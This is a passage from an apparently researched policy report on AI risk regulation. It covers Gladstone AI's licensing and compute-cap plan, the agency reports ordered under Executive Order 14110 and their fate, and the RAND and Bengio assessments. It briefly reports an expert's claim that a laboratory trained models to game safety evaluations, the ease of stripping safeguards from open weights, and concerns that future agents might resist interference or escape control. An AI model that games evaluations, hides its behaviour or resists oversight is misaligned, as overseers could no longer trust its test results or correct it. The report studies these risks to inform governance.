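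Under the third line, the government would fund research on AI safety and security, including alignment methods that would still work for AGI, and develop standards for the companies. But Harris and colleagues warned regulators not to rely heavily on evaluations, the tests developers and governments use to find dangerous abilities. An evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it has none. A developer that knows the questions in advance can also train the model to pass, and teaching a model to hide a behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour. TIME reported that an expert with direct knowledge of one laboratory's practices believed the laboratory was already gaming its evaluations in this way.

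The fourth line requires legislation and has a time horizon of four or more years. Congress would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to write rules and issue licences. Developers would need its permission to train or deploy a model above one compute threshold, and training above a higher threshold would be illegal. The agency could raise this upper cap once it had enough evidence that the most advanced models were safe, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. Harris and colleagues hoped the cap would also moderate the race between developers and slow the development of faster chips.

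Along with the licences, new liability rules would set out who pays when an AI system causes damage and how far responsibility extends to other companies in the supply chain. The most serious violations would carry criminal penalties. The government would also gain emergency powers, from suspending a single licence to imposing a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the government used these powers without good reason.

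The proposed ban on publishing weights would apply only to powerful models, but violators could face prison. Edouard Harris and his colleagues were swayed by how cheaply users can remove the safeguards. He told VentureBeat that nobody knew how to measure how dangerous other people could make an open-weight model. He presented the controls as a way to continue open releases safely later on, and told TIME that the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had some sympathy for the concern but asked whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe. His objection is strong if the United States acts alone, but much weaker if other countries adopt the same rule.

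The fifth line would bring in those other countries. The United States would first build agreement on the risks and then write the safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, while a separate AI Supply Chain Control Regime would let the United States and its allies limit the spread of advanced AI technology. These two bodies could work against each other, because a treaty on training compute needs China, which has little reason to sign if the allies are also restricting its access to chips. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, thought the five lines contained good ideas but told Krietzberg that such rules would probably be among the hardest to create.

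### Breakout timelines and compute tiers

Harris and colleagues decided where licensing should start by using an AI breakout timeline, which is the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current state of the art. Similarly, breakout time in nuclear policy is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A longer timeline gives a government more time to notice and respond. As an example, they designed rules under which an actor would need 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions.

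The resulting example sorts models into four tiers. The table sets its thresholds beside the higher ones that Zvi suggested.

| Tier | Threshold in the plan's example | Zvi's suggestion | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10^23 FLOP | Below 10^24 | Few or no restrictions |
| 2 | 10^23 | 10^24 | Developer checks the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam; 70 per cent or more puts it in Tier 3 |
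| 3 | 10^24 | At least 10^25, more likely 10^26 | Strict safety and security rules, including protection of the weights |
| 4 | 10^25 | At least 10^27, more likely 10^28 | Training forbidden |

A developer could choose to enter Tier 3 in return for protection from strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless. The example cap is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level at which Executive Order 14110 only required a report. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, but a common estimate is 2.1 × 10^25, which would put GPT-4 in the forbidden tier after it had already been on sale for a year. TIME instead placed the example cap just above GPT-4 and Gemini. Under either account, the next generation of models would have been illegal to train.

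A calculation shows how a breakout timeline becomes a limit on hardware. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the plan. Suppose that an equivalent of GPT-4 takes 2 × 10^25 operations and that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Eighteen months is about 4.73 × 10^7 seconds, so in that time one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^22 operations. The actor therefore needs

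2 × 10^25 ÷ (1.9 × 10^22) ≈ 1,060 chips.

To get at least 18 months' notice, a government must stop unlicensed developers from using more than about 1,060 such chips for this purpose, or at least find out when they do.

Now suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. After two years, training the same model takes a ninth of the operations, or about 2.2 × 10^24. About 120 chips can then train it in 18 months, and an actor who still has 1,060 chips can finish in two months. If the compute needed halves each year instead, as in the UK government's discussion paper, the 18-month run takes about 260 chips. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

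A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective in the same way. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to train an equivalent of GPT-4 falls below 10^25 in less than eight months and below 10^23 in just under five years. To keep the model covered, the agency would have to divide its threshold by three every year, which would bring in smaller and smaller companies and eventually university laboratories. A cap might speed this up, since developers who are not allowed to use more compute have a stronger reason to find better algorithms.

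How much this matters depends on the purpose of the threshold. A fixed threshold can work for years if the aim is to oversee the newest models, because their developers keep using more compute, and it will cover more models as training budgets grow. If the aim is to stop a particular dangerous ability from spreading, it fails once developers can produce that ability with less compute than the threshold. The plan has both aims. LawAI, an institute that studies the law of AI, argued in 2025 that updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law that is never updated may soon stop covering the systems lawmakers had in mind.

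TIME reported that the plan acknowledges the same problem. Harris and colleagues wrote that limiting the spread of advanced AI through compute could become impractical if algorithms improve enough. They suggested that the new agency might consider blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but conceded that this could harm American industry and might not be feasible. It would also extend the controls from a few large companies to any researcher working on more efficient algorithms, which is a heavy burden to impose to keep a threshold useful.

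### The dispute over the thresholds

Zvi supported the proposal's structure but objected to its low thresholds. He thought little would happen if someone leaked the weights of GPT-3.5, which falls in Tier 3 of the example, and that better models would be freely available within a year anyway. A ban from 10^25 would go even further and undo progress already made. He expected such low limits to drive development abroad and make an international agreement harder to reach. He advised agreeing on the tiers first and then bargaining over the numbers.

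Edouard Harris replied in a comment on the essay that all the numbers were examples, meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set of licensing thresholds from the plan's principles. He said any specific recommendation would have gone out of date before officials finished reading it. Zvi accepted the correction but answered that readers would treat the numbers as proposals unless a warning accompanied them everywhere.

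The text supports Harris. Even the executive summary says that regulators should set their own thresholds and update them. But a regulator who accepts the 18-month target for GPT-4 and the worst-case assumptions behind the example will arrive at similarly low thresholds. To get thresholds like Zvi's, the regulator would have to accept a shorter warning time, make more optimistic assumptions or decide that GPT-4 is not dangerous enough to protect. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous the models of early 2024 were, and calling the numbers illustrations does not settle that.

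### The guide for Congress

In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) announced a shorter guide for Congress based on the plan. The guide recommended tiered licences for companies that develop models, make AI hardware or run data centres. It also called for liability for accidents, recklessness and deliberate misuse, and for open hearings on both subjects. It gave new prominence to legal protection for whistleblowers, which makes sense because much of the company's evidence came from staff who feared the consequences of speaking publicly. The announcement did not mention a cap on training compute or a ban on publishing weights.

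The guide would nevertheless require developers to show with high confidence that a model was safe and secure before developing it, instead of testing it after training. Harris and colleagues had themselves argued that tests cannot prove the absence of dangerous abilities even in a finished model, and no one can test a model that does not exist yet. Unless researchers found a new way to predict how a model would behave, a strict agency could refuse every application, and a lenient one would have to accept the kind of assurance that Harris and colleagues distrusted.

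## What became of the reports ordered by Executive Order 14110?

While Gladstone was finishing its plan, federal agencies were studying several of the same questions on President Biden's orders. They completed most of their reports before he left office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day but left most of the finished documents alone, and one study came out two months after the revocation. In May 2025, however, Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, the only one of these documents that made federal research money conditional on compliance. By September 2026 they had not published a successor.

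### Questions with deadlines

In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden instructed federal agencies to work on AI risk, assigning each task to a named official, usually with a list of people to consult and a deadline. Homeland Security and NTIA both had to make recommendations on regulation, whereas the UK government had only described the dangers.

The agencies given deadlines for finishing their work met them or missed them by a few days. Homeland Security had 180 days, until 27 April 2024, and submitted its report in late April, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had the same deadline and published the DNA framework on 29 April. NIST and NTIA had 270 days, until 26 July. NIST published its guidance on generative AI that day, and NTIA followed on 30 July.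 Biden's only deadline for the National Academies study was for signing the contract, so the study was still under way when he left office.

Executive Order 14110's definition of an agency leaves out independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, so Biden could only encourage them to contribute.

For critical infrastructure, such as power and banking, Biden planned a sequence from study to regulation. The responsible agencies had 90 days to assess how AI could make infrastructure fail or easier to attack. Homeland Security then had to build NIST's risk framework into its safety guidelines for operators, and White House officials had another 240 days to start making suitable parts of those guidelines compulsory. Even if everyone kept to the timetable, that last period ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before the change of president, so regulation would probably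 depend on the next administration.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Homeland Security's report focused on chemical and biological agents, according to CDO Magazine. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quoted officials' warning that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland". Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office that wrote the report, said in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower the barriers for everyone, including people who meant harm.

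Besides information, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reported that access to a laboratory remained an obstacle. But officials were concerned that an attacker could use cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, to develop parts of a weapon unnoticed. They also pointed to limits in American biological and chemical security rules and in their enforcement, which a government can address without regulating AI models.

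The recommendations included a way to disclose problems to the government without fear of prosecution and new guidelines for handling sensitive scientific data. FedScoop described them as building on voluntary pledges companies had already made to the White House. The recommendations were much milder than the licensing system Harris and colleagues had proposed two months earlier, even though Biden had explicitly asked for ways to regulate the models. Neither the consultation behind the report nor the UK government's literature review could measure how much a model would help a novice.

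Biden gave the National Academies a broader task, asking how AI could increase biological risks, how it could reduce them, and whether training AI on the government's own pathogen data could be dangerous. Their committee's report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, concluded that existing tools could design relatively simple molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch. The data needed to train a model to do that did not exist. The committee therefore advised the government to monitor data as well as models. For instance, if researchers assembled a dataset linking viruses' genes to how easily they spread, officials should start looking for models that had learned to predict or design that trait.

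### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biden's order also dealt with DNA synthesis, a physical step between a computer design and a biological weapon. Researchers routinely send genetic sequences to companies that make the DNA and mail it to them. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening works whether the customer got the sequence from an AI model or a textbook.

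The US government had recommended screening orders for synthetic DNA since 2010, but only as good practice. Companies wrote their own standards, which they updated in 2017, and the government revised its guidance in 2023. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts that Biden then told agencies that fund life-science research to make screening a condition of their grants. Under OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with federal grants would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that followed the framework. A company could still refuse to screen and sell to buyers spending private money, but it would lose the federally funded scientists as customers.

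The framework was meant to become stricter. According to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, companies were to try to screen for additional sequences that make an organism more harmful, even if they did not come from a regulated pathogen. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, were to build screening into the machines. A new definition of a dangerous sequence was due on 13 October 2026, after a government group assessed the science.

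### NIST's guidance for developers

NIST's *Generative AI Profile*, published in July 2024, was written for companies rather than for the President. It applies NIST's existing risk-management method to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve kinds of risk, including help with weapons, false information, bias and environmental damage, and suggests more than 200 voluntary actions for organisations.

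The same day, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which dealt with deliberate harm by users. The institute advised developers to estimate a model's dangerous abilities before building it, protect the weights from theft, test for misuse, release the model only once they had the risks under control, and keep watching for misuse afterwards. A second draft, published on 15 January 2025, had more on biological, chemical and cyber risks and on open models.

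While Biden's order was in force, companies covered by its reporting requirement had to give the government the results of safety tests based on NIST's guidance. NIST could therefore influence what they reported, though it had no power to punish them. After Trump revoked the order, developers could still follow the guidance, but the order's reporting requirement no longer applied.

### NTIA's case for leaving weights open

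NTIA had to address the most contentious question, which was what to do about powerful open-weight models. It received 332 public comments, held two public events and reviewed existing research. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024), it advised the government not to restrict such models for the time being but to monitor them and be ready to act.

The conclusion depends heavily on how NTIA defined marginal risk. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology such as search engines, and greater with future open models than with those already on the internet. The last condition matters because restricting future releases would not remove the models that are already available.

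A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose 100 people in a country could build a certain weapon using books and search engines. A closed model raises the number to 110, an open model already in circulation raises it to 113, and a new open model would raise it to 115. AI as a whole would then have added 15 potential attackers, but banning the new model would prevent only two of them. Two people could accept all four numbers and still disagree about how serious the risk is, if one is considering AI as a whole and the other is deciding whether to ban the new model.

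NTIA judged from the evidence available in mid-2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing and similar deception were the most likely near-term problem. It called the danger of AI escaping human control speculative, but noted that people could remove an open model's safeguards and give it more access than its developer intended.

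NTIA then compared three policies. Restricting the publication of model weights could keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and hostile states, but would make it harder for outside researchers to study models and could drive investment abroad. Restrictions would also achieve little if other countries allowed publication, and some commenters argued that the US Constitution protects sharing weights as speech. Actively promoting open models would help small companies and academics, but would make it harder for the government to understand and reduce the risks. NTIA chose the policy in between, which was to build the ability to detect and respond to serious risks.

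NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only after its release, when it is too late to restrict it. It therefore proposed studying the most capable closed models, because open models would probably have similar abilities months or years later. It called this delay the "policymaking runway". It also wanted the government to encourage audits of some closed models and, where the law allowed, to require them.

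NTIA's plan could work only if open models took longer to match closed ones than the government took to respond. If an open model matches a closed model's dangerous ability after eleven months, but officials need three months to discover the ability, three to assess it and six to issue a rule, the rule comes a month too late. NTIA did not estimate either the lag or the response time, and it admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The plan therefore required a larger and better-staffed government effort than existed, even though its immediate advice was not to restrict the publication of open models.

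Officials also had to decide which models to watch. The order's minimum of tens of billions of parameters was soon out of date. Within six months, Meta had released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Many biological design tools were even smaller. NTIA advised officials to use size and training compute only for a first selection, and to consider a model's data, abilities and users as well.

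To show how monitoring could lead to action, NTIA sketched a decision grid for AI that helps someone build a weapon. Officials would ask how much training a person needs in order to succeed with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
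| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of certain kinds, "materials" means restricting particular supplies, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who retrain a closed model with sensitive data. NTIA intended the grid only as an illustration of options officials might consider. Still, 11 of the 16 cells include restricting models. NTIA was prepared to consider the same kind of measure as Harris and colleagues once there was evidence that a model enabled ordinary people,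 or those with limited training, to build a weapon.

### Two studies, two defaults

In February 2024, Harris and colleagues urged the government to consider criminal penalties for publishing the weights of powerful models. The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* pointed out that such a ban could affect Meta, which was about to release Llama 3. In July 2024, NTIA reached the opposite conclusion, although the two studies agreed on many of the basic facts.

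The State Department wanted a plan for catastrophic risks, while Biden asked NTIA, an agency that works on telecommunications and internet policy, to cover the benefits of open models as well as their dangers. Having to consider the benefits gave NTIA more reasons to allow these models.

The studies also covered different periods. Harris and colleagues were planning for AGI, which they thought might arrive within a few years. In its summary, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". A government could consistently let people download the open models of July 2024 and forbid the publication of AGI, but it would have to decide where to draw the line, and the studies do disagree about that.

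NTIA and Harris and colleagues disagreed about what a government should do when it lacks evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ban would cost the economy $10 billion and that the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 trillion. The ban is worth its price if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than one in a thousand. Nobody can measure a probability that small for a technology that does not exist yet. NTIA would not restrict anything until it had evidence that the risk exceeded the benefit. Harris and colleagues thought that with so much at stake, developers should have to show that the risk was low enough.

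Irreversibility supports Harris and colleagues' position, because a government can lift a ban but cannot undo a release. But NTIA argued that a ban would stop the research needed to find out whether it was justified, and so might stay in place for years without good reason. NTIA had the better case where the models of 2024 were concerned. It found no sign that open models helped would-be attackers more than the internet did, and comparable models were already in circulation. Its argument weakens as models become more capable, unless the government has built the monitoring system that NTIA's advice relied on.

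### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order along with many others, including orders on immigration, climate policy and diversity programmes. The new order mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). In it, Trump directed the heads of the White House's domestic and economic policy councils to review all agency actions taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

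Three days later, Trump issued an order specifically about AI, *Executive Order 14179* (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to look for actions under Biden's order that conflicted with, or might hinder, a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where appropriate and lawful, but could keep the rest. The order singles out only two Biden-era documents for revision, both budget office memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and doesn't mention any of the risk studies by name.

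Rules are more likely than research to fail this test. A duty to report large training runs burdens American developers, so an official can easily call it an obstacle to dominance. The official would find it difficult to say the same of a paper on how terrorists might misuse AI, and a president who wants to protect the country may find it useful.

Biden had also used emergency powers over foreign trade to plan rules for cloud companies with foreign customers. In *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025), Trump reported the order's revocation to Congress under the laws governing those powers. Biden had signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024 to meet one of the order's deadlines, as he stated in *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024). Revoking the order did not cancel the memorandum, but Trump had his national security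 adviser review all of Biden's security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

### The fate of each report

The second order also gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write a plan for American leadership in AI, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan contains more than 90 policy actions, according to Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*. It covers several subjects from the reports that Biden ordered, and is unrelated to Gladstone's plan.

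| Document | Status on 20 January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Finished, April 2024 | Neither January order named it; it was advice and had no legal force |
| NTIA on open weights | Finished, July 2024 | Still on NTIA's website in June 2026; the White House plan went further in favour of openness |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Final, July 2024 | Voluntary guidance; the White House plan called for changes to the framework it belongs to |
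| NIST's guidance on misuse | Second draft, five days old | Still a draft when the order behind it ended |
| National Academies on AI in the life sciences | Under way | Published March 2025 |
| Framework for screening synthetic DNA | Published April 2024, with stricter rules planned | Trump ordered its revision or replacement in May 2025; no successor by September 2026 |

NTIA's recommendations fared best. The web version, *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, was still online a year and a half into Trump's second term. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House moved from tolerating open weights to encouraging them, the option NTIA had considered and declined. It argued that start-ups should not have to depend on one supplier, that many organisations cannot send sensitive data to a closed model's owner, and that researchers need access to weights.

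All three arguments also appear in NTIA's report. But advocates of open models had been making them for years, so the overlap is weak evidence that NTIA influenced the plan. The White House also wanted the world to use American open models instead of Chinese ones, a motive that mattered less to NTIA. The proposal not to restrict weights counts as adopted, although advice not to act is easy to follow. The government has adopted NTIA's monitoring proposal at most in a weaker form. CAISI has tested some Chinese open-weight models, but this falls well short of the system of indicators, thresholds and prepared responses that NTIA described.

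NIST's work met more resistance. In the *2025 AI Action Plan*, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its main framework for AI risk. The generative AI profile, a companion to that framework, covers false information, bias and environmental damage, so the same objections apply to those parts of it, but not to its advice on weapons and computer security.

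The DNA framework is the clearest case of a later president interrupting a policy. Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on biological research gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The deadline passed in August 2025, but more than a year later ASPR, the federal health emergency agency, still had a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* promising an update once the new framework was available. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* describes the grant condition as countermanded and the future of screening as uncertain.

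Yet the administration still supported screening. The *2025 AI Action Plan* proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers. It called for the government to enforce this requirement rather than rely on suppliers' assurances, which would be stricter than Biden's policy. The White House thus revived the proposal on paper within three months of ordering its replacement, but scientists were left without a working rule.

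Trump's order also called for legislative proposals within 180 days on research that receives no federal money. In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group ARI welcomed this but urged OSTP to approach Congress sooner and ask it to write the funding condition into law and authorise rules for everyone the condition does not cover, including owners of benchtop synthesisers. In June 2026, scientists, security experts and former White House officials were still asking for compulsory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026).

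### Why the reports outlasted the order

Revoking an order to write reports stops unfinished work, but withdrawing a finished report takes a separate decision. By January 2025 Homeland Security, NTIA and NIST had carried out their main tasks under Executive Order 14110, so the revocation released them from duties they had mostly fulfilled.

Agencies also have powers of their own. Congress gave NIST the job of developing standards long before Biden became president, and NIST can publish voluntary guidance without an executive order. Both of Trump's January orders state that they do not affect the authority the law gives agencies. The National Academies, a private non-profit institution, were working under contract, and revoking an executive order does not by itself end a contract.

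Having little binding force also helped most of these documents survive, and the longest-lived may be the one that had the least effect. No company had to follow Homeland Security's report or the NIST profile, so nobody had to sue or lobby to get rid of them. The DNA framework, however, affected what scientists could buy with their grants, so officials who wanted a different policy had to deal with it directly.

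NTIA's recommendations require specialists to test new models, measure the gap between open and closed ones, and keep updating the warning signs, while the National Academies' require someone to monitor new biological datasets. If Congress does not fund this work or agencies reassign the staff, the recommendations lapse without any official withdrawing them, even if the reports stay online.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 contains nine main tasks, eight of them with deadlines of 30 or 60 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Service noted that some of the tasks given to agencies resemble those in Biden's order, though the emphasis had shifted from safety in general to cybersecurity. One task was to decide which models the new system should cover. Biden's officials had faced the same problem with their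 definition based on parameters, and NTIA's list of better criteria was still on a government website.

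## What did advisory boards and scientific panels conclude?

Three of the studies came from outside the agencies and the small field of AI-risk consultancies. A board of security experts wrote one for the State Department, RAND researchers wrote another for Homeland Security, and an international group of scientists under Yoshua Bengio wrote the report that governments had agreed to commission at Bletchley. The three studies described what AI could do at the time much as the UK papers and the action plan did. The differences are over what AI might do later and how much evidence a government needs before it acts.

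### The State Department's advisory board

The International Security Advisory Board's report on AI and arms control became public almost four months before Gladstone's plan. The board found that AI could help the United States detect and deter hostile nuclear weapons programmes early. It was more worried about biological and chemical weapons, and warned that AI "is likely to lower barriers" to developing them.

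Physical differences between the weapons help explain why AI could be useful against nuclear weapons but increase the danger from the others. A nuclear programme needs uranium or plutonium and large plants to process it. Inspectors and satellites can find these, so software that sifts images and trade records helps governments detect a programme. A biological weapon can be made in a small laboratory with equipment that hospitals and universities also buy. This leaves governments less to detect, and an attacker's main obstacle is more likely to be a lack of knowledge and skill, which AI might help overcome.

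The board's warning is a forecast and gives no estimate of how far the barriers would fall. Because it concerns people misusing AI, a reader can accept it without believing AI will ever match humans or escape their control.

### RAND's comparison of six hazards

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) compares AI with five other hazards for the US Department of Homeland Security. It summarises unclassified studies that the team found in research databases.

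The 2022 statute required the assessment to cover the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues counted deaths as well as damage to well-being and institutional stability. This matters for AI because people could lose power over their own affairs without anyone dying.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain; depends on human decisions, among other things | Few observations and little rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |
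| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Appears to be rising |
| Pandemics | Human behaviour makes them more likely | Strong for natural outbreaks; little for accidents and engineered pathogens | Appears to be rising |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good near-term temperature forecasts; tipping points uncertain | Appears to be rising |
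| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km across hits every 10 million years or so | Geological record and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen; records incomplete | Steady or falling |

The probability of the natural hazards can be roughly calculated. A supereruption has an annual probability of 6.7 × 10^-5, or about 0.2 per cent over 30 years, and the chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid impact in the same period is about three in a million. No such calculation is possible for AI. Estimates for nuclear war are hardly more useful, even though experts have studied the subject since 1945, so AI is not unique in lacking an agreed probability. But researchers know what a nuclear explosion does to a city, while they are unsure both how likely an AI catastrophe is and what form it would take.

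Willis and colleagues concluded that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and possibly disempower humanity. The six hazards therefore overlap. Suppose AI raised the annual chance of an engineered pandemic from 0.10 to 0.15 per cent. An analyst could count the extra 0.05 percentage points under AI or under pandemics, but counting them under both would overstate the total risk. A ranking of the hazards would depend partly on which the analyst chose.

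The team also listed ways to reduce each risk. For AI, these included human oversight of high-stakes decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a harmful system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The pause is listed only as an option, not as a recommendation. Under response and recovery, the list for nuclear war includes stockpiles of food and medicine, but the entry for AI is "not applicable" because nobody knows what kind of disaster to prepare for. That goes too far, because if AI does its damage by making a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely, the stockpiles and vaccines listed for those hazards would still help.

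For all six hazards, the study recommends that the United States and other countries make risk assessment part of how they manage them, pay for research, expand international dialogue, and write plans when there is adequate evidence for them. Where the uncertainty cannot be resolved, they should adapt their planning to it. Most of the study's findings about AI fall under this last recommendation, which does not specify how strict precautions should be. Harris and colleagues thought the same kind of uncertainty justified licences and a compute cap.

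### The scientific report ordered at Bletchley

Bengio's group had six months to write the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024. Seventy-five experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The report focused on general-purpose AI at least as capable as the leading models at the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.

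The experts reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were making each unit of compute 1.5 to 3 times as useful each year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute was increasing by a factor of 6 to 12 a year, a range that includes the 8.6 implied by the UK government's figures. If these trends continued, by the end of 2026 some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute as the largest models of 2023, and use it 3 to 20 times as efficiently. The experts disagreed about how much progress this would bring. Some expected slow progress and others extremely rapid progress, depending largely on whether they thought more compute and refined methods could fix problems such as factual errors or that new discoveries would be needed.

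Bengio and his colleagues could explain what is known about a risk and how well a technical safeguard works, but they did not comment on which policies were appropriate. They left it to politicians to weigh risks against benefits and decide how cautious to be. This rule is useful in a project involving both the United States and China, since governments that would not agree on licensing may still agree on what an experiment found.

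Avoiding policy judgements completely is hard. The group concluded that the precautionary principle, the idea that a government should not wait for certainty when the possible harm is grave, implied an urgent need to build consensus and spend resources on understanding and addressing the risks. This is a mild policy judgement. Focusing on risks without a full account of the benefits also affects readers' impressions, even without a recommendation.

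### How the group recorded disagreement

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* presents most disagreements in its main text and often explains their source. For example, some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report attributes this disagreement partly to the lack of an agreed method for estimating the likelihood. It does not record how many experts took each position, so readers cannot tell whether a view was common or rare.

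Members of the advisory panel could also have their remaining objections printed at the end. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. He found the tone excessively negative and feared that policymakers would think the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also wanted more on social effects and how regulation might reduce them, and considered the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. The contributors declared that they still disagreed on several major questions, so the absence of other printed objections does not mean that everyone else agreed with every sentence.

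The interim report was a first attempt. For the next edition, Bengio wanted to consider more studies and be more explicit about how convincing each one was. He also planned to give more space to the environment and to unequal access to AI around the world. He had refused input from companies for the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, although his group cited their published research. For the next edition, he invited companies and civil society to submit evidence.

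The first full edition appeared in January 2025 under a shorter name, *International AI Safety Report* (2025). By then the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, had joined the bodies that nominated the panel. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026. It has 93 authors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, neither of whom contributed to the interim report. Only five of the sixteen members of the interim writing group are among the 93, so changes in judgement between editions may reflect new writers as well as new evidence.

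### Biological misuse

The interim report separates three ways AI might help someone make a biological weapon. AI could provide information, help with hands-on laboratory work, or make possible a pathogen worse than any that exists. Researchers had tested only the first to any extent. The few studies that compared people using a model with people using the internet gave mixed results, and no study had examined whether models helped with hands-on laboratory work. Specialised biological tools could already redesign proteins and predict which mutations might help a virus evade immunity, but using them well took expertise.

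The group found no clear evidence that current models helped malicious users obtain pathogens more easily than the internet did. It also warned that statistical significance, the usual test of whether a result could be chance, might be a poor guide to danger. In a hypothetical trial, 25 people plan a dangerous experiment with a model and another 25 plan it with only the internet. Five succeed with the model and two without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 42 per cent of the time, so the result is far from significant. But the same result could also occur if the model more than doubled the number of capable attackers, so a small trial that finds no clear effect offers little reassurance.

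In October 2023, the UK government had found no comparisons of AI with web search. By May 2024 there were a few, but they were inconclusive. Willis and colleagues also found little evidence about engineered pandemics, whether or not AI was involved.

The advisory board's warning that AI is likely to lower barriers and the scientific report seem to conflict because the board was describing where the technology was heading, while Bengio's group was mainly assessing existing models. Much of what Harris and colleagues wrote about biological attacks was also about where the technology was heading. Bengio's group found future threats hard to assess and hard to rule out, which is compatible with the board's forecast but does not support it. The two differ on chemical weapons because the board included them, while Bengio's group declined to assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because there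 was too little scientific work to review.

### Loss of control

Bengio's group reported broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of escaping human control. As in the UK papers, the concern was that people might hand over more and more decisions to future systems under economic pressure, and that capable future agents might resist interference.

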